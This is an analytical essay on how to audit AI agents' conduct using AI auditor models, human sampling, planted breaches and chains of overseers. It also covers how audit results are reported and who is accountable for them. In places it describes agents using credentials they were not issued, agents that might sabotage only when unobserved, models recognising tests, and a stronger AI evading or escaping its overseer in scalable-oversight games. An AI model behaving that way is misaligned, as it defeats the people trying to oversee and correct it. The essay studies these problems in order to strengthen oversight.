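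Few governance questions are this simple. Only a third of the rules that Datla and colleagues extracted from the AI Act's articles on high-risk systems had an objective pass-or-fail test, and having such a test is a much weaker requirement than having a formal definition. Formally defining a rule such as "avoid causing harm" would mean settling most of what people disagree about. Number theorists already agreed on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis that Mathlib defines, but no library holds an agreed definition of harm. If someone proved that a model satisfied one company's definition, the dispute would move to that definition.

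A formal check can also establish that something is true without showing why. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet. A yes or no may be enough for the credential rule, but a company that wants to prevent the next breach also needs to know how the agent got the key.

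### People judging a random sample

Suppose the company runs five auditor models over its 10,000 transcripts. People can find out how well the models work together by reading a random sample of the transcripts that all five passed, without examining the models themselves. The fraction of the sample that contains a breach reflects the failures of all five models, including failures they have in common, so people don't need to know how correlated the models' errors are.

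The number of transcripts that people must read depends on the precision the auditor wants, and hardly at all on the size of the archive or the number of layers. If they read 300 and find no breach, the auditor can put the breach rate among the passed transcripts below about 1%, whether there are 10,000 or 10 million. At half an hour per transcript, that takes 150 hours. The auditor still can't claim that there are no breaches, since a 1% rate in 10 million transcripts would mean 100,000 of them.

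But the readers are checkers too, so premise 2 may seem to apply again. They will miss some breaches, and someone will have to find out how many. Suppose the auditor estimates that they miss 20%. If they find breaches in 1% of the sample, she divides by 0.8 and gets a corrected rate of 1.25%. If they really miss 30%, the true rate is 1.43%, so a fairly large mistake about the readers has changed the answer by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Checking whoever measured the readers' miss rate would usually change the answer by even less, so the auditor can reasonably stop after a step or two.

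This works only if the readers find most breaches. If they miss 90%, the corrected rate is 10%, and if they miss 95%, it is 20%. When readers are very poor, a small error in judging how many breaches they miss can therefore double the estimate. Readers who never recognise some kind of breach provide no information about it.

Good readers can do poorly if they see the model's verdict first, because people tend to defer to a machine's output even when they could have done better alone. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,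 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Rating an X-ray differs from searching a log, so the figures may not carry over. But an auditor should worry that deference to the models would make her readers miss breaches. The models passed every transcript in her sample, so readers who know this start each one with a verdict of "no breach", which is wrong in exactly the cases they are there to find. If deference cut their detection rate from 80% to 40%, they would find four breaches instead of eight in a sample with ten. She can mix in some flagged transcripts, hide all the models' verdicts and have the readers record their own before they see them.

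Some material is too hard for people to check fully, even without a machine's influence. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka reports that twelve referees spent four years on it and declared themselves 99% certain. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which was completed in 2014. METR's investigators had no such formal check for agents' compressed messages, which people struggled to read.

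People can also fully understand a case and still disagree, as the legal experts in AIReg-Bench did. More reading would not have revealed a correct answer. In such cases the auditor can measure how often a model agrees with informed people, but someone with the authority to interpret the rule has to decide what it requires.

### Giving the monitor a reason to work

Economists usually worry less about whether a monitor can find violations than about whether the monitor will bother, or will take a bribe. Hurwicz's lecture is about this version of the regress. Economists sometimes call an arrangement self-enforcing if no participant gains by being the only one to depart from it. Hurwicz objects that this definition considers only the moves the rules allow. Someone willing to cheat may gain a great deal, so the rules need enforcers, who may cheat too.

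Leonid Hurwicz thought Juvenal, the Roman poet who asked who would guard the guards, was too pessimistic. Some enforcement needs no guard, such as spikes at a car park's exit that slash the tyres of drivers leaving the wrong way. Some people, whom he calls intervenors, have the power to uphold the rules and are led to do so by their own ethics. Voters can act as the top level of guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption.

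Hurwicz also describes a circle of three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so no fourth guard is needed. This contradicts premise 3, but Hurwicz says that the circle succeeds if watching produces truthful behaviour, and most of the original doubt was about whether it does. Three guards could watch one another in this way and still agree to split the treasure.

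*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain of guardians who have no ethical motives. Each guardian monitors the next, and any two neighbours can make a deal to avoid a punishment. In this model, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. The result doesn't rule out Hurwicz's intervenors, because it depends on the guardians having no ethical motives. But it does show that a circle or chain of purely self-interested monitors needs something to prevent deals between neighbours.

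*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) addresses another difficulty. When everyone complies, a diligent monitor and one who never checks both report no violations, so the employer can't tell them apart. Rahman's solution is a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring. The employer secretly arranges an occasional violation and pays the monitor for reporting it. Compliance is then only nearly universal, because the employer orders a few violations. Economists call this virtual enforcement.

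A small example shows how the payments work. Suppose a person reviews transcripts and reading one costs her $10 worth of effort. If she reads it, she judges it correctly. The company pays her $1,500 for each planted breach she reports and fines her $20 for each false report. Real breaches are rare enough to ignore, and her basic pay is the same whatever she does. Her average gain or loss per transcript is:

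| What the reviewer does | No planted breaches | 1 planted breach in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes everything unread | $0 | $0 |
| Flags everything unread | −$20 | −$4.80 |
| Reads everything | −$10 | +$5 |

Without planted breaches, she does best by passing everything unread. If 1 item in 100 is a planted breach, reading brings in $15 on average (1% of $1,500) for $10 of effort. Flagging everything brings in the same $15 but costs $19.80 in fines. Reading is worth her effort only if the company plants more than 1 breach per 150 items. Hurwicz describes a real, similar arrangement in which judicial officials set up a sting operation against an agency whose staff took bribes and shared them with their supervisors. The officials were not elected, but the operation helped their careers, so self-interest was enough to motivate them.

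Most of the assumptions behind the table fail when the reviewer is a model:

- The model keeps no bonus and saves no effort by skipping a transcript, so the payments give it no reason to change. Its developers could reward it during training for finding planted breaches, but it might then learn to recognise planting instead of breaches.
- The scheme relies on the reviewer being unable to tell a planted breach from a real one. Models often recognise tests.
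- Rahman's contract addresses monitors who could do the job but would rather not. A model that misses a breach because it cannot follow a long transcript will miss it at any price.
- The agent that commits the planted breach must not warn the reviewer. If both are copies of one model, the agent may leave signs that the reviewer recognises, even without any agreement between them.

When the checker is a model, planted breaches can still measure how often it misses them, but the incentive has to apply to the people responsible for the model. A company can write a contract under which a vendor loses money whenever its tool misses a planted breach, which gives the vendor a reason to improve the tool. The company needs to keep control of the planting, because a vendor that knows which transcripts contain the breaches can collect full payment without checking the rest.

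### A ladder of overseers

The hardest system to check is one more capable than anyone or anything people already trust. One proposal is to work up to it in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and calculates how often it would succeed.

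They treat each step as a game between an overseer, the "Guard", and a usually stronger system that tries to evade it, the "Houdini". Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use. If the Houdini's rating exceeds the Guard's by *g* points, then

chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*g*/400))

The Guard wins half its games when the ratings are equal and 1 in 11 when its rating is 400 points lower. An AI's rating in a particular game can differ from its general ability. The researchers model skill at a game as flat until general ability reaches some minimum, then rising in a straight line until further ability no longer helps. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

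They had language models play four games against one another and fitted these lines to the results. They then calculated the success rate of a ladder from a trusted model to one 400 points higher in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
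| Debate | Choose the correct answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that a model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, which makes its figure look much better than the others. Backdoor Code is the most like an audit. More capable models won more often as attackers there because they were better at making flaws that worked at all, not because their flaws were harder to spot.

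The rates are low partly because every step has to succeed. When several checkers read the same transcript, one catch can be enough, but on a ladder one failure puts an untrustworthy system in charge of the next step. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, all five succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). To reach 90% overall, each step would have to succeed about 97.9% of the time. Showing that with planted faults would take more than 140 tests per step without a miss.

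More steps can still help, because each one then covers a smaller gap. Whether this makes up for the compounding depends on how the game treats players of equal ability. The following figures apply the researchers' formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that game skill rises point for point with general ability:

| Number of steps | Neither side favoured | Overseer favoured by 400 points |
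|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the game favours neither side, because the overseer loses more than half the games at every step and each added step gives it another chance to lose. If the game favours the overseer, two steps do better than one, but four do worse than two. Designing a task in which faults are easier to find than to hide can therefore help more than adding overseers.

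The four games are weak evidence about real oversight. The researchers told the models to deceive, and all the models were from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also tested only single steps and calculated the rest, and they note that errors on a real ladder could depend on one another. Better methods could plausibly raise the success rate of each step, but developers would need to measure every step to show this, and near the top, people may no longer be able to tell whether the overseer was right.

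Repeated use makes the requirement stricter. If each ladder has a 1% chance of failing and a developer uses a new one for every model it releases, the chance of at least one failure reaches about 50% after 69 releases. Engels and colleagues use the same calculation to define a "half-life" of control for cases where a single failure would be permanent.

### Questions with and without an end point

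For the credential rule, where to stop adding checkers depends on cost and evidence. The company can pay for complete login records and a short program to compare them with the list, or for 150 hours of human reading. It can also plant breaches to keep its human reviewers attentive. Each option leaves some doubt, but the auditor can estimate how much and decide whether reducing it is worth the money.

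Now suppose the company asks whether its agents would sabotage its work if they were sure nobody was watching. Nobody has stated that question formally enough for a small program to check. People can read a random sample of transcripts, but an agent that sabotages only when unobserved would produce the same transcripts as an honest one. Faults that researchers plant may be unlike the ones a model acquires by itself, and a ladder requires success rates that nobody has measured for this task. More auditor models might still find something, and a confirmed finding would be valuable. If they find nothing, the company can't work out how much safer it should feel, and the chain of checkers still has no end.

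## Reporting an AI-assisted audit and who answers for it

Most people who rely on an audit report cannot repeat the audit. They haven't seen the transcripts, and they don't know which prompts the auditor tried or how carefully she read the flags. So the report has to include enough detail for them to judge how wrong its conclusion could be, and name someone who will answer for it.

### What a reader needs

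An audit report should open with the claim and the criterion, including the dates covered and the version of the policy. It should name the auditor model and give its exact version, prompt, settings and threshold, since changing any of these can change the error rates. It should also state what the model had access to, because "the model checked every transcript" is misleading if some runs left no transcript.

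Measured error rates are useful only with a description of the test cases, because a model that finds six kinds of planted breach may miss a seventh. The report should also state how many transcripts people read, how they chose them, and whether they had already seen the model's verdicts when they read them.

Failed runs are easy to leave out of a report. Suppose an auditor tests a prompt on 30 planted breaches and it finds them all. This normally rules out a miss rate of 10% or more with about 95% confidence. But if she tried five prompts on separate sets of 30 and reported only the one with a perfect score, the confidence falls to about 80%, and a reader who doesn't know about the other four can't correct for it.

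If the audited company removed anything, readers need to know what kind of information it was and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* addresses redactions for four companies in one sentence, which states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers list their evidence, including five passages missing from the public version of the document under review. They also try to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public material, so that readers can see which ones they are taking on trust.

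The core of the report for the credential rule fits in a table. The figures continue the example in which people read all 650 flagged transcripts and a sample of the rest. The other details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agents used a credential the company had not issued in about 197 of 10,000 runs from March to May (95% interval 165 to 295). People confirmed 162 of these, 160 among the flagged transcripts and 2 in the random sample. |
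| Criterion | Credential rule, policy version 2.1. Failed logins count as use, and another agent's consent is no excuse. |
| Not covered | 60 runs that appear in the login records but have no transcript |
| Auditor model | Exact name and version; prompt and settings in an annex; threshold 5 out of 10 |
| What it saw | Transcripts in chunks, each with the list of issued credentials, but without the agents' closing summaries |
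| Error rates | Found 240 of 300 planted breaches of six kinds; flagged 50 of 1,000 harmless transcripts |
| Read by people | All 650 flagged transcripts and 500 random others, with verdicts hidden. In a separate test, the readers found 57 of 60 planted breaches. |
| Relations | One developer made the auditor model and most of the agents. The company paid for the audit. |
| Failed runs | One earlier prompt, dropped after missing 25 of 50 planted breaches. The model refused 40 transcripts, which another developer's model classified. |
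| Redactions | The company removed the names of 12 internal systems. No finding depends on them. |
| Responsible | The auditor's name and signature |

Anyone can recompute the estimate from these entries and see that the interval covers only sampling error. If the readers miss 5% of breaches, as their own test suggests, the best estimate is closer to 207.

### Why the auditor answers for the tool

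Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, states in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that the human auditor is always accountable for a company's audit, even when AI is used. According to ACCA's *AI related risks in audit*, the firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, remain fully responsible for its quality under existing standards.

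To hold someone responsible, we must be able to question them and, if they did the work badly, take away their money or licence. A model has no money or licence to lose. If an audit firm could blame its tool, it would keep the savings from using a cheap one while investors paid for the tool's mistakes. The firm can sign a contract that makes the tool's vendor pay for errors, but the investors didn't sign it and relied on the auditor's name.

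Mark Babington of the FRC says auditors must be able to explain how they used AI, "challenge its outputs and stand behind the evidence" (quoted in The Irish Times, *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness*, 2026). Shergadwala found that a model's stated reasons can vary from run to run while its verdict stays the same, so an auditor who quotes those reasons has not explained why she relied on the model. She can explain what she asked it to do, how she tested it and which evidence she read herself.

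In 2025, Deloitte Australia corrected an assurance review whose evidence nobody had checked. The firm had written the review for the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000, and it covered a system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed for the first time that it had used a generative AI model. It also repaid the final instalment of its fee.

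The government department said that the recommendations had not changed. They may well have been sound, but as in Yoo's experiment with evidence from the wrong case, a plausible conclusion had hidden bad support. A junior employee could have looked up every reference in a day or two. Deloitte paid, not the company that supplied the model.

### What the audit firms measured

In 2024, the Financial Reporting Council asked Britain's six largest audit firms how they approve and monitor automated tools, a few of which used AI. It published the results in its *Thematic Review* (2025). Every firm tested tools before use, for example by comparing their output with the expected output, but none formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. Firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences, and one reported usage against targets.

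Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the form used to approve it, although others said they covered limitations in training. Firms usually retested a tool only when it changed, and relied on the tool's owner to notice the change. One firm required a new test at least every three years, but that interval would be far too long for an auditor model whose supplier may update it several times a year.

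These answers show that large, heavily regulated firms could formally approve AI tools and use them widely without collecting the data needed to tell whether audits had improved. They don't show that the tools made audits worse. They describe the second quarter of 2024, when the firms used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids, so they don't show whether firms measure the effect now.

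The FRC's later *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) addresses this gap by suggesting that firms monitor a tool's failures and their effect on audit quality. It also warns that small errors can grow as one component processes another's output, and that information can become distorted even if every component works properly. One remedy it suggests is to have a second model, or the same model with different instructions, review the first model's work. In METR's experience, a second analyst on the same model made the account worse, which is a reason to measure the benefit of such a review before relying on it.

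In one example from the FRC's guidance, a model summarises a company's board minutes, and the auditor still has to read the minutes herself. The hypothetical firm considered a more complex tool that might have made this unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough. The FRC sets no maximum error rate, leaving that to professional judgement. This is reasonable for guidance that has to cover many tools, but it means outsiders can't tell what standard a firm applied unless the firm reports it.

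In a three-sentence notice at the top of the guidance's web version, the FRC warns that an AI tool converted the text from a PDF and that no human verified the conversion. It also tells readers that the PDF is the official version and where to find it.

By November 2026, at least one firm had gone much further than chatbots. KPMG had more than 100 AI agents audit a company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized British companies, alongside the ordinary audit, according to The Irish Times. KPMG's UK head of audit said the AI sometimes asked better questions than her staff and went into much more depth. A person had to step in when an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. An audit partner signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG did not rely on it for its formal opinion.

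Running two audits side by side is a good way to test a tool, and it is prudent not to rely on the new one. But "better questions" is KPMG's assessment of its own product. The firm could publish how many problems each audit found that the other missed, which would begin to provide the measurement the FRC found lacking.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who can redact or delay

Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho surveyed audit regimes in finance, health, the environment and other fields in their 2022 paper *Outsider Oversight*. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable, and that much depends on the institutions around them, including the rules on who may audit, what access auditors have by law and what happens after a bad result.

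How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change what they report, as a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

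AI companies still choose their own assessors, which experts cited in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* see as a problem. The companies have become more open in other ways. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. That access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

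OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, and OpenAI can ask for publication delays. The table compares two of these arrangements with Anthropic's and with the separate terms under which METR published two reports on Anthropic in November.

| Assessor | What the company can remove | What the assessor can tell readers |
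|---|---|---|
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance; no veto | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |
| METR, November reports on Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
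| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how the limits affected its conclusions |

The November reports show how much evidence a right to redact can keep from readers. METR judged how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown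 calls, research group says*.

The right to redact did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL also quotes METR as finding that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

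Critics think OpenAI's terms are too restrictive for the assessments to count as independent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves members of some assessment teams and can choose which employees they interview. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes screening assessors for security risks and conflicts of interest, which is easy to defend. Choosing the interviewees is harder to justify, because they may not include the employee who knows about a failure.

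Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects against gossip and misunderstandings, but it gives OpenAI some control over witness evidence, which an auditor may need most when the logs are incomplete. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so.

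Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Financial auditors face a similar conflict. In November, the FRC warned that auditors who pass on insights from AI tools to their clients can endanger their independence, especially if the work was not part of the audit (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessor who helps to fix a system should not also certify it.

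Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers can compare the conclusions with all the evidence. A regulator entitled to the same report would be better placed to reassure the public, because the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI.

### Auditing a company with its own model

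METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents relied on OpenAI's model, which raises a separate question about whether the investigation was independent. The choice can be reasonable, since the company may refuse to send confidential logs to a competitor, and its own model may be the strongest available.

Money is part of the difficulty. OpenAI gave METR free model access for that investigation, and KSL reports that AI companies also supply access it uses in other evaluations, research and engineering. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. An evaluator who cannot finish her work if the company withdraws its model is operationally dependent, even if she is unpaid.

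The auditor model also makes errors, and she can measure some of them. Suppose she plants 100 breaches in transcripts of agents that run on the auditor model itself, and 100 similar ones in transcripts of another developer's agents. If the model misses 35 of the first set and 20 of the second, its miss rate is 15 percentage points higher for agents that run on the same model, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 27. She would then need another model, or more human reading, to check those agents. Finding no gap would be reassuring about ordinary bias, but the model might still have recognised the test and behaved well because of it.

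An auditor who uses the company's model can still judge independently, and she can confirm any breach it flags by reading the transcript. But if the model finds no breaches by the company's agents, readers should give that finding little weight until a person or an unrelated model has reread a random sample of the transcripts. The auditor should also insist on a fixed version of the model, so that the company can't change it during the audit.

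### What laws and standards require

Three documents, all from 2025, come closest to regulating audits of advanced AI. One is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. The code requires evaluations to be rigorous and reproducible, which would cover an AI judge, but it sets no test that the judge must pass.

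California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to report how far third-party evaluators were involved. It does not require an outside audit. A developer that redacts these documents must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Auditors elsewhere could sensibly adopt the same rule for redactions.

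ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies and procedures for handling AI. Its published scope does not mention AI as an auditing tool. The certificate concerns a company's procedures, so a reader should not take it as evidence that the company's agents obey the credential rule.

None of the three sets a maximum miss rate for an auditor model. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't settle which tools those outsiders may use. Under the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), financial auditors already have to document AI tools on the file of each audit that uses them, although the firm can keep much of the material on a tool's development centrally. Auditors of AI systems could adopt this practice without waiting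 for a law.

### Whether more reporting helps

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known argument against piling up such requirements. He argued that organisations respond to audits by making themselves easy to audit. They produce records and procedures, auditors check that these exist, and everyone feels reassured, although nobody has examined whether the work itself is any good.

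The firms in the FRC's review closely fit this description. They had approval forms and usage counts for their tools, but no measure of whether the tools improved audits. The table for the credential rule could have a similar problem. A company could fill in every row truthfully and still leave readers worse informed than before, if it planted 300 obvious breaches and reported that its model found them all.

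The case for disclosure is that outsiders sometimes catch errors that insiders missed. Rudge could expose the false references because the Deloitte report was public and listed its sources, just as METR's published breakdown of its 100 traced messages lets readers spot the miscount. Both mistakes were in details specific enough to check, but someone still had to check them. Many other reports may contain similar errors that nobody has read closely enough to find, so these two cases don't show that publication usually leads to errors being caught.

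Power's argument is therefore strongest against entries that could not have shown a bad result, such as "A human reviewed the results", which will appear in both good and bad reports. An entry such as "People read 500 unflagged transcripts and found two breaches" gives a number that could have been embarrassing and that someone else can test. A regulator could pick 50 of the unflagged transcripts at random and have her own staff read them, which would take about 25 hours at half an hour each. If 5% of the unflagged transcripts contained a breach, rather than the 0.4% the report implies, careful readers would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one.
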